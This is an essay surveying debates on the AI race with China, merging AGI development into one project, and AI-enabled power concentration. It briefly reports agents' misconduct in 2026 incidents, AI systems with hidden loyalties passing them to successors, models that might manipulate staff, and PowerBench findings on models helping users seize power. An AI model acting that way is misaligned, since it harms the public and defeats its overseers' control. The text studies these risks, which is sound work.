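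*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". This belief assumes that a technological lead lasts, that rules greatly slow innovation, and that speed without rules makes a country more secure. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The first matters most here, because a lead that disappears in a few months leaves little time for safety work and can't settle a contest between great powers.

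### What a decisive strategic advantage would take

Bessent's argument depends on a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as one large enough for "complete world domination". The usual reasoning is that AGI could automate most labour, huge numbers of AI workers would speed up science and industry, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would lead to military superiority.

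Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first is enough to dominate rivals. If AI capability came in numbered levels, someone with level 30 AI might dominate a rival at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. Past general-purpose technologies also took a long time to change the military balance, and military strength still depends on manufacturing large numbers of weapons.

Keeping a rival fifteen levels behind would be hard. Catching up tends to be easier than pushing ahead, and a rival can train its models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies were at about level two or three in 2025, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a leading state. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures are from 2025 and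 rely on standard tests, where scores bunch near the top even when real abilities differ. But the best Chinese models with public weights were still only months behind in late 2026.

The strongest reply is that recursive self-improvement could turn a short lead into a huge one. If automated research ran ten times as fast as today's research, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at today's rate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a developer is also most likely to lose control in this situation, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. I think this is right, but a government might still place great value on a small chance of lasting dominance.

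Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a state with far better AI could not safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker could never rehearse a strike that had to destroy every warhead, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and find other ways to deliver them. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain such an advantage may still attack to prevent it.

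### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a state races when the wish to get AGI before others is the main driver of its AI policy. They argue that racing is against the state's own interest and set out their reasoning as a game between two states. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the states.

| Outcome | As supporters of racing see it | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting that the winner could dominate |
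|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of numbers shows a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced than that both did. In the last column, a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

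These changes alone do not defeat the case for racing. Even in the last column, racing is better for a state if its rival races and no worse if the rival holds back. The argument against racing therefore also depends on the claim that a state's choice affects its rival's. If the rival is certain to race when this state does, racing is worth 1, and restraint is worth more if it gives the rival a more than one-in-three chance of holding back. If the rival would race regardless, restraint is a mistake on these numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they leave open whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If a race between two states is worse than losing, restraint is better even when the rival is certain to race.

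*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) describes three dangers for the United States. The same two philosophers wrote it with Matthew Rendall, who works on international relations, so the papers are not independent.

The first risk of starting a race is being overtaken. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. A government that provokes a rival into racing may lose a contest it was comfortably leading.

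The second danger is war. Governments cannot easily measure AI the way they count missiles, so both sides might overestimate their chances in a conflict. A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might hand launch decisions to machines, as the Soviet "dead hand" system partly did, or attack before its rival's lead became decisive. Rendall and his co-authors think leaders are unlikely to start a nuclear war over something they regard as science fiction, though clear signs of runaway AI progress could change that. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is the most obvious place for a crisis. Triolo fears that Beijing might move against it if American companies seemed close to AGI.

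The third danger is losing control. A race leaves less time for alignment, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Rendall and his co-authors quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who say officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative seemed to be defeat, and compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In 2018, Brockman had written that OpenAI should adopt the opposite outlook, "better red than dead".

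Aschenbrenner's plan was meant to deal with the third danger. The United States would build a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and his co-authors reply that China would have to not interfere while this happened and then accept American terms. The US government would also have to care about safety once it was ahead, and they see little sign of this in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could even help a dictator at home. These doubts are more about politics than technology, so a different administration could resolve some of them.

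Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterrence in place of racing. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that came close to superintelligence, first through covert action and cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but doubt that it would last. Developers will need fewer large, visible data centres as algorithms and chips improve, and better security may stop covert sabotage and cyberattacks from working, leaving only missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation that both sides can verify.

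### The case that speed could steady relations

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, takes nearly the opposite view in her chapter of the same RAND collection. She thinks the long period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. In a security dilemma, each side assumes the worst about the other's defensive measures and responds in kind. Between 1945 and 1962, this kind of uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster and more open transition to AGI would shorten the dangerous period. AGI might then help prevent wars by simulating how a blockade or sanctions would play out, so that rivals misread each other less.

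Kreps argues that speed helps only if governments and companies can follow one another's progress, for example through published tests, measurements of computing power and audits of hardware. She admits that a state may fall behind if it is open and its rival is not. A race gives both sides a reason to hide what they have, so it is hard to have both the speed she wants and the openness she relies on. She also expected full AGI to be 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the period of uncertainty will be short in any case, and governments will have less time to set up the checks.

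She also says little about losing control of AI. A system that misleads its own developers would be a poor adviser in a nuclear crisis, and two governments that relied on similar systems might make the same mistake at the same time. Her chapter is a more persuasive case for openness than for speed.

### Whether China is racing

China wants to lead in AI and has said so since its 2017 plan, but Rendall and his co-authors find no sign in its public statements or behaviour that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, who concludes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story of such a race. American technology companies have an interest in this story because a foreign threat gives them a good argument against regulation. Abiri reports that OpenAI, in a 2025 submission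 to the US government, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* pointed to behaviour that also looked unlike a race between states: governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and developers were giving away many strong models. Triolo adds that China's leading AI companies are civilian, with little or no connection to the army. This is weaker evidence against a race than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic are also civilian companies, and they are trying to build superintelligence.

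There are other reasons for caution. A secret state programme would not show up in public statements. Rendall and his co-authors also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. The evidence supports the claim that China was not visibly racing, but it is a weaker guide to what China would do if it thought the United States was about to win.

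Bessent claims only that China will not pause, which could be true even if China isn't racing. The effect of an American pause would then depend on how much China's progress relies on American progress. A country that follows a few months behind, partly by learning from the leader's models, would probably slow down somewhat if the leader did, while a country pursuing superintelligence on its own would use the pause to get ahead.

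## Putting development in one project

A government that wants a long lead over foreign rivals without a race at home could merge the country's frontier labs into one project. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, fewer teams tend to leave a bigger gap behind the leader, which lets the leader take more care. A merger would also pool chips and researchers, which might lengthen the country's lead. The government would have fewer sites to protect from theft, and one decision could halt all frontier training in the country, whereas OpenAI's pauses in 2026 applied only to OpenAI.

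Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how much of each gain a single project would deliver in practice. Forethought, a research organisation, presents it as a rough research note, and its judgements rest more on argument than on data.

### Racing at home and abroad

Merging the companies would reduce racing among them, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside a large project can still compete, and the fair comparison is with several well-regulated companies rather than unregulated ones. Rivalry also does some good, because companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors.

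In 2024 Forethought wrote that regulating the bad effects of racing between Western companies was "pretty feasible". That looks more optimistic now, because in September 2026 the United States still had no national law that let the government block an unsafe model.

Merging the American projects could lengthen or shorten their lead over China. Suppose American companies are 12 months from a dangerous level of capability and China is 18 months away. If pooling computing power gets the Americans there in 9 months, their lead grows from 6 months to 9. But if the merger also prompts China to combine its own labs and get there in 14 months, the lead shrinks to 5 months and both countries reach the dangerous level sooner.

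In the good case, the merger gives safety researchers 9 months to study the dangerous system instead of 6. Their total time stays the same, because China still arrives in month 18. The extra three months are useful, since Forethought considers the period between human-level AI and superintelligence especially valuable for safety work.

Other effects could shrink the lead. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less, and China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. If a government merges its companies to beat China, its leaders will also find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, however far ahead they are.

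### Guarding one project instead of several

If a thief has an independent 20% chance of stealing the best model from each of three equally advanced companies, the chance of at least one theft is about 49%. A single project with the same defences would cut that to 20%, and a government could probably defend one project better than three companies could defend themselves.

But a single national project is also a more tempting target. If foreign spies tried so much harder that their chance of success rose above 49%, the merger would have made theft more likely. They might also attack earlier, before the project had its defences in place. Some weak points also increase with the number of people and buildings, so a big enough project could have more of them than three companies do.

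Forethought leaves open whether merging projects would make theft less likely overall. A merger would protect models better against criminals and small states than against China, which has the strongest motive to steal them and the means to attack a well-defended project. The US government could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them, without a merger.

### Who would notice a careless project

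A single project has no competitors, who would be the people best placed to expose its mistakes. Few others have the technical knowledge to recognise malpractice, and even fewer have a commercial reason to publicise it.

The incidents of 2026 suggest that this loss is serious but that rivals are not the only check. Hugging Face and Transluce both helped expose the agents' misconduct, though neither was competing with OpenAI to build the most capable model. METR and Redwood Research investigated because OpenAI gave them access. A single project could keep most of these checks if it let outsiders investigate and published their findings, but a secret national project would probably do neither. Its employees would also be less free to object, since those who resigned would have no other frontier lab in the country to join.

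A merger would concentrate power in two further ways. First, competing companies sell customers better AI sooner and more cheaply, while a monopoly could keep its best systems to itself. Second, a single project would work much more closely with the government than one of several companies would, so the project and the government would be less independent of each other.

### Forethought's verdict

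Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether centralising AI development would be good or bad, and that no one should be very confident it would be good. Its best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good. The deciding reason is the concentration of power, including the risk that a small group would use the project to seize control. A well-designed project could have checks and balances and could let many companies sell access to its models. But these would only be policies, and the project could reverse them more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

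This guess depends heavily on how dangerous misalignment is. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, and recognises that many people's estimates are higher. Someone with a much higher estimate could agree with Forethought about every other factor and still want a single project, if they expected it to stop when it should. Forethought says it could also be wrong if only a single project can be made secure enough, or if China lacks the computing power to respond to a merger.

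Some people favour planning a single project now because they think one is inevitable. They argue that training costs keep rising, that the leading developer might pull far ahead once AI does AI research, and that governments will want control for national security. Forethought finds none of these reasons decisive. It argues that the market has room for two developers if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. A government could also require the leading developer to sell its older models to rivals, and it can get involved through contracts, as it does with weapons manufacturers. Since Forethought wrote, costs have kept rising and half a dozen companies are still competing.

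Other arrangements fall between a merger and a free market. A central body could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train anything significantly more capable. The second design would let one decision-maker stop everyone, which is the most valuable part of a merger for anyone worried about loss of control, while leaving competitors in place to watch one another.

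Forethought therefore recommends work that would help whether there is one project or several, such as better security. A RAND paper summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473* gives the US government similar advice. Because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown, the paper recommends that the government invest now in keeping its options open, for instance by developing ways to monitor computing power and verify agreements.

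### Seven safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks what would make a project safer if the US government took direct control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether to centralise. Her proposals draw on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't report how many people she interviewed or how far they agreed, so the proposals are informed suggestions rather than a measure of expert opinion. Much of the support for them comes from practices in other dangerous industries.

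| Feature | How it would work | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical teams report at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed capability; staff can dissent anonymously | Leaders who hear of a danger too late, or never |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run; longer halts need more senior approval | A dangerous run that continues because nobody present may stop it |
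| Board oversight | Civilian technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approve or refuse major steps | Leaders who ignore safety advice or can't judge it |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors test whether safeguards work; a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | Safeguards that only appear to work, and risk estimates that suit the project |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts outside the project track foreign progress and plan for crises | Racing an imaginary rival, or improvising in a confrontation |
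| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | Wanting an international halt but having no way to police it |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how much authority AI researchers have and how far they may speed up the work | Research that outruns human oversight |

The pause protocols are the most detailed. A worried employee would need to reach only one designated contact, who would carry out the halt. That person would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the system to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. The president could also order an immediate halt.

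Before a model could pass certain checkpoints, such as internal use or wider access to other systems, its developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, because an inconclusive test would stop the project instead of letting it continue.

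Her proposal for urgent reports is modeled on CRITIC, a system that the US government set up in 1959 to alert top officials to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time it took for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when it had weeks of warnings but did not connect them.

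That example also shows that most of the seven features don't require a merger. Any company could set up better reporting, stronger audits and a plan for automated research, and a government could fund verification while leaving the labs separate. Hastings-Woodhouse sees one clear advantage in a single project, since it could adopt one set of thresholds for pausing without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. That would remove the domestic competitive pressure that Anthropic's old promise to pause faced, but not the pressure from abroad.

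The features would also conflict with the most likely reason for creating the project, which is to win a race. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than those of 2025. If the project followed her rules, it would have to pause until researchers made the necessary breakthroughs, and she thinks it should prepare to do so. But a government that had taken over an entire industry to win the race would be under great pressure to weaken the rules, and Congress could revoke any legal authority it had given the board.

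Hastings-Woodhouse bases her case for an independent geopolitics division on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Several of its scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. For example, it had accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. She wants the people who estimate China's progress to have no part in building AGI, so that they have no reason to exaggerate the threat.

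### A Manhattan Project for AI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, according to MeriTalk. This was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as capabilities beyond anything China had created.

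The recommendation didn't say how to invest the money, and the commission emphasised partnerships with companies, so it may not have wanted a literal merger. But the purpose was clearly speed. A project like this would end racing between American companies and openly intensify the race with China.

The US government has since compared a quite different program, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) quotes the official description, which calls the two comparable in urgency and ambition. The mission, which began in November 2025, applies AI to science. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only 19. The program spreads money over hundreds of teams and does not change who controls the frontier labs.

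Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The bomb had a single customer, while AGI would be useful to almost everyone, so some researchers look to international projects that built things for civilian use.

### CERN and Intelsat

CERN is a European physics laboratory that its member states fund and run together. A CERN for AGI could belong to a group of allies or to most of the world. It would share influence and benefits more widely than an American project, and rival powers might find it easier to accept. It would need a lot of public money. Keeping secrets would be hard with staff from dozens of countries, some of whom might have diplomatic protection. Physicists at CERN can publish what they find, but a laboratory building AGI might have to guard its models against theft for years.

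Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, had a more commercial design. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how its members put in capital and paid to use the satellites, in exchange for service, a share of the returns and access to the technology. An American company managed the system, and private contractors competed to build it.

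The voting rules let the United States block any decision but not make important ones alone. It began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the US share, so the United States had to win over at least one European country. On some matters, the additional requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

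Governments set Intelsat up quickly. Congress passed the founding law in August 1962, and the partners signed interim agreements two years later. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969. A small group of allies had negotiated first and put off the hardest questions. The United States promised to renegotiate in exchange for early control, and from 1973 the permanent agreements capped its share of the vote at 40%.

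An Intelsat for AGI would probably be harder to create. AGI matters far more to armed forces than communications satellites did, so governments would be less willing to share it. The US government also had much more control over satellites from the start, because it owned all the American launch technology. But the United States depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites. It needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, so its allies have a reason to expect a real say.

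Intelsat did not stop others from building satellites. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik stayed small and so did little harm, but a rival AGI project might build something dangerous even if it stayed small. Forethought claims only that Intelsat would be a practical model for an international AGI project, not that such a project is desirable. Forethought's later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, attributes most of the benefit to two conditions. The project must have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and it must make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

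### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes keeping AGI in companies but letting investors worldwide buy shares in them, including individuals, pension funds and foreign governments, even those of rival powers. The host government, most likely that of the United States, would set safety rules and could forbid a dangerous model, but would promise not to nationalise the company or force out foreign shareholders. There could be one such company or several, and Bostrom doesn't say which would be better.

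He favours this model when time is short mainly because most of it already exists. A treaty organisation could take years to negotiate and would then depend on untested rules, whereas investors and courts already know how to deal with shares. AI companies would resist the model less than a government takeover, and it wouldn't need huge sums of public money. He also hopes that foreign leaders who own part of an American project will feel less need to race against it or sabotage it. He concedes that, at present, this wouldn't be enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects.

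Bostrom argues that the model would also be fairer than a national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts the coefficient at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for shareholdings worldwide. It would be 0.96 for a national project in which all Americans had an equal stake and nobody else had any.

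That is a small difference, and the figure for shareholdings is partly a guess. The figure also measures ownership more than control. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy a stake in Anthropic, but the founders still hold a majority of the votes. Bostrom would ideally spread votes as well as profits, although his example allows founders to hold shares with a thousand votes each.

### The four models compared

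In *Open Global Investment*, Algon (2025) compares these models in more detail, often relying on personal judgement where Bostrom gave no opinion. Algon expects the investment model to take months to set up and each of the others to take years.

| | Manhattan Project | CERN-style laboratory | Intelsat-style consortium | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | The US government | Member states | Member states, as investors | Shareholders anywhere in the world |
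| Who can stop development | The US government | Member states, under a voting rule they would have to agree | The United States, or most of its partners voting together | The company or its host government |
| Who shares the benefits | The United States, and others if it chooses | All members | Members, through returns and access | Investors, and governments through tax |
| Time to set up | Years | Years | Two years for the original | Months |
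| Effect on competition | Ends it at home, probably worsens it abroad | Eases it among members | Eases it among members | Ends it at home only if there is one company; may ease it abroad |
| Effect on loss of control | One authority can stop, but the project exists to go fast | Members can stop together, but theft is harder to prevent | Members can fund safe uses and ban unsafe ones | Two bodies can each refuse, but both may profit from going on |

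None of these models would prevent anyone else from building AGI. To create a monopoly, a government would also have to ban other projects at home and persuade or compel foreign governments to do the same. If governments could agree on that, they might also agree on a common limit without merging their projects. AI Futures' *AI 2040* proposes almost the opposite of a merger. Under its plan, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

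### Objections to open investment

Wei Dai, who turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic because of the risk of human extinction, objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing that risk. Bostrom replied in the discussion beneath his paper that it would be wrong to confiscate money from people who had followed the existing rules, and that praise and blame were better responses. He would accept higher taxes on enormous gains, such as an extra 10% on incomes above a trillion dollars, if they stopped well short of confiscation.

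Others doubted that any government would keep its promises once AGI mattered to national security. Bostrom pointed out that foreigners still buy American government bonds. This is weak evidence, because a government can pay its debts reliably and still seize a company that it thinks could decide a war. His paper also describes stronger safeguards, such as keeping the company's data centres in several countries and giving foreign governments electronic keys that, used together, would shut down critical hardware. But a government that feared losing a race would be reluctant to give foreigners that power.

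Critics also complained that the model does nothing about an AI that tries to take over. Bostrom answered that every model for building AGI has this problem, but that under his, two parties can refuse, the company and the host government, while a Manhattan Project has only one. A member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drawn up plans for halting AI development, replied that a halt would deal with the problem directly. Bostrom agrees that his model would not suit someone who wants to stop AGI completely, but he thinks alignment is more likely to succeed than a shutdown.

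Two vetoes help only if someone is willing to use one. The company would lose revenue by stopping, and the host government would lose taxes and perhaps its lead. Bostrom also counts on wealthy and influential shareholders in many countries to defend the company against confiscation. Those shareholders would have good reason to oppose a pause of several years, which could cost them much of their investment.

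## The danger of concentrated power

A single AGI project would put the most capable AI under a few people's control, whether a government, a group of states or a company ran it. Those people might use the AI to take over a country. This is the main objection to concentrated governance, and solving alignment would not answer it, because an AI system that follows its operators' instructions more faithfully is more useful to an operator who wants to seize power.

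Power is already very unequal, but no one is close to having all of it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns even 1%. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe a much worse situation in three parts: AI lets a small group gain power, the group uses it to disempower most people, and the new order becomes too entrenched for anyone to contest or reverse. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentrated power alone does not show that this will happen. Anyone who predicts it must explain why the usual ways of correcting an abuse of power would fail.

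### Why seizing power has needed so many people

A dictator can't run the ministries, guard the streets and keep the power stations going alone. Soldiers have to obey, officials carry out orders and most people turn up for work. Any of them may refuse, and a plotter who needs thousands of helpers must expect some of them to reveal the plot. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have also depended on a ruling coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who could remove them.

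*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup. Once AI systems can fight, administer and plan as well as people do, a leader would no longer depend on people who might refuse orders, because AI systems that won't refuse could replace them. According to the report, such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, where coups are extremely rare today. The report describes three ways it could happen and proposes safeguards against each.

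| What the group obtains | Why it needs fewer people | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems openly loyal to one leader | The leader no longer relies on soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order | Rules that government AI must not serve partisan interests; no one person directs enough military AI to stage a coup |
| AI systems with a hidden loyalty | Armed forces adopt systems that secretly serve someone at the developer | Independent audits of models, training data and code; strong internal security; several suppliers for critical systems |
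| Sole access to the most capable AI | A few people gain a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers that nobody else can match | Sharing capabilities with several independent parties; disclosing how the developer uses its computing power |

A hidden loyalty would be especially hard to remove, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. 80,000 Hours warns that a system with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later systems, until some of those are used in the armed forces.

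Armies may automate slowly and test new weapons thoroughly, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect of most institutions. That would leave people able to refuse orders for many years. But a coup doesn't require a fully automated army. In several past coups, a few battalions succeeded because they persuaded the rest of the army to stay out. A government that fears a foreign rival may also hurry its testing, so a race between states could make a coup at home easier.

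Most of the safeguards need someone to enforce them, and the person with the most authority to do so may be the one they are meant to restrain. The best time to adopt them is therefore before anyone knows who could seize power. Most powerful people have reason to agree to them then, since they could easily lose out to a rival. Davidson and colleagues also advise governments not to centralise AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

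### Whether the AI would refuse

Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and developers could train AI systems to do the same. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 24 current models, half of them American and half Chinese, refuse to help people gain power. The requests were set in workplaces, markets, governments and other contexts. Each named a goal but no method, so a model could not refuse because of the method.

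On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests from users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone. They refused 14.5% when the user only wanted someone else to lose power, and 23.6% when the user wanted to take someone else's power for themselves. For this last kind of request, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when the victim was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The models therefore gave at least some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society.

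That is less alarming than it sounds, because some of the requests concerned fiction, and a model could help with many of the others by suggesting lawful methods. Martorell and colleagues also switched off reasoning, which may have changed the models' answers. Models refused 20.3% of a comparison set of sensitive requests that shifted no power, so some of their refusals probably reflect general caution. But refusals in the comparison set did not rise with the number of people affected, which suggests that models treat taking power from a society as worse than taking it from one person.

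The models also refused more often when the user said it was an AI agent. The odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shifted power. This could matter if a plotter relied on many agents that had to persuade one another to take part.

Refusals protect much better against outsiders than against the people who run a lab. An outsider has to use the models that labs sell, but can choose the one that refuses least, and average refusal rates for requests that shifted power ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%. Someone in charge of a lab could train a model to stop refusing or use a version that was never trained to refuse. Davidson and colleagues therefore want labs to secure such versions against their own staff and leaders.

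### Losing power without a coup

80,000 Hours describes two slower routes to concentrated power, one economic and one through information, which could work alone or make a coup easier. Governments currently have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work more, pay more tax and rarely rebel. If AI companies supplied most of the tax revenue, that reason would largely disappear. And if a few companies' systems wrote most briefings and filtered most news, people might not realise how much power they had lost, or be able to organise in response.

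*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, offers a more hopeful view. It argues that the remedies for most such disempowerment are political, since people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. These rights are an obstacle to anyone who wants to rule alone. But they become less useful if AI changes society much faster than elections are held, or if officials no longer depend on voters for anything except their votes.

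Having several AI projects would do little to block the economic route to concentrated power. Six companies could compete fiercely and still, together, make most people's work unnecessary.

### The argument from temptation

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues that even sincere good intentions among a project's founders are a poor guarantee that its power will be used well. The title refers to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner enormous power and gradually corrupts them. The post is deliberately one-sided, and Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project might still be the best option.

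People behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Because it is hard to hide one's motives for long, this pressure also shapes what people want. Once someone has enough power, others can no longer do much to reward or punish them, and subordinates stop bringing them bad news. People who are willing to do slightly unethical things to gain power are also more likely to get it, and they may then persuade themselves that those things were justified. A project that people expect to become very powerful will attract more people like this.

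Sutskever and Brockman had a similar fear about Musk in 2017. Cotton-Barratt concludes that nobody in such a project should have too much say over who else holds power in it. That recommendation also applies to companies, including Anthropic, whose founders hold a majority of the votes.

Someone more optimistic about human nature could reply that power corrupts mainly because rulers are afraid. A ruler who fears a coup has reasons to jail critics and reward loyalty over competence. With a perfectly loyal superintelligence, the ruler would have nothing to fear, could be generous while giving up almost nothing, and could ask for honest advice at any time. But a ruler has to want honest advice to ask for it, and someone who answers to no one may see little need to reconsider. The reply also depends on the ruler being a fairly typical person, while the contest for control of the project may favor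 someone unusually ambitious.

Cotton-Barratt also makes an objection that would hold even if the ruler were good. If one organisation could overpower everyone else, other people would live as they pleased only because it allowed them to, and they would be unfree in the way that a slave with a kind master is unfree. On this view, building such a project without the public's consent wrongs people even if it later treats them well.

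### Competition as a check on power

A group that wants to seize power needs much better AI than everyone else. Commercial competition keeps this advantage small, because a company that holds back its best model for long will lose customers to rivals that don't. Its customers, including newspapers, courts, opposition parties and other governments, can then use models nearly as good as those its own leaders have. Cotton-Barratt thinks even three projects would be much safer than one in this respect, because the other two could punish one that behaved badly. Forethought tentatively opposes a single project because of this danger. It adds that a hidden loyalty is harder to install unnoticed when rival developers have experts who could recognise it.

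By one measure, the AI industry has plenty of competition. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score.

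| Stage | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 10,000 | 1 |

Customers can choose among competing labs, but the labs depend on near-monopoly suppliers. One of these suppliers, or the state that controls it, could cripple every lab at once. This dependence could also restrain a single American project, which would need foreign suppliers until it had all the chips it wanted.

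Computing power for AI is probably more concentrated than cloud computing in general. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the computing power for AI. Even if the three companies held exactly two-thirds, split equally, they alone would add about 1,480 points to the index, more than Akimitsu finds for the whole cloud market.

The figure for model use is also a poor measure of the danger of a coup, because it counts what customers use, not what the labs have built. Nine companies could have equal sales even if one had a far better model that it used only internally. Competition did not prevent Anthropic from gaining a lead of several months with Claude Mythos. If using AI to do AI research extended such a lead to several years, customers and rivals would lose most of their power to restrain the leader.

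Competition is also a weaker check when only a few firms lead. Two or three chief executives can collude much more easily than twenty can, and one government can pressure them all. Any firm's leaders might try to seize power, so adding a firm helps only if it lowers the other firms' chances of success by more than the chance that its own leaders succeed.

### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

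James O'Sullivan, who lectures on technology and culture at University College Cork, thinks that warnings about superintelligence themselves concentrate power. His December 2025 essay, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the heads of AI labs make themselves indispensable by warning of a catastrophe that only they seem able to prevent. They say that AGI is coming whatever anyone does and that someone less responsible will build it if they don't. If the public believes both claims, O'Sullivan argues, it will let them have vast sums of money, light regulation and the final say, and asking voters first will begin to look like a luxury.

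O'Sullivan also objects that these warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. He mentions warehouse workers whose every movement is directed by software, and people who spend their days viewing violent and abusive material to train content filters. He says governments have put their strongest efforts into hypothetical future systems.

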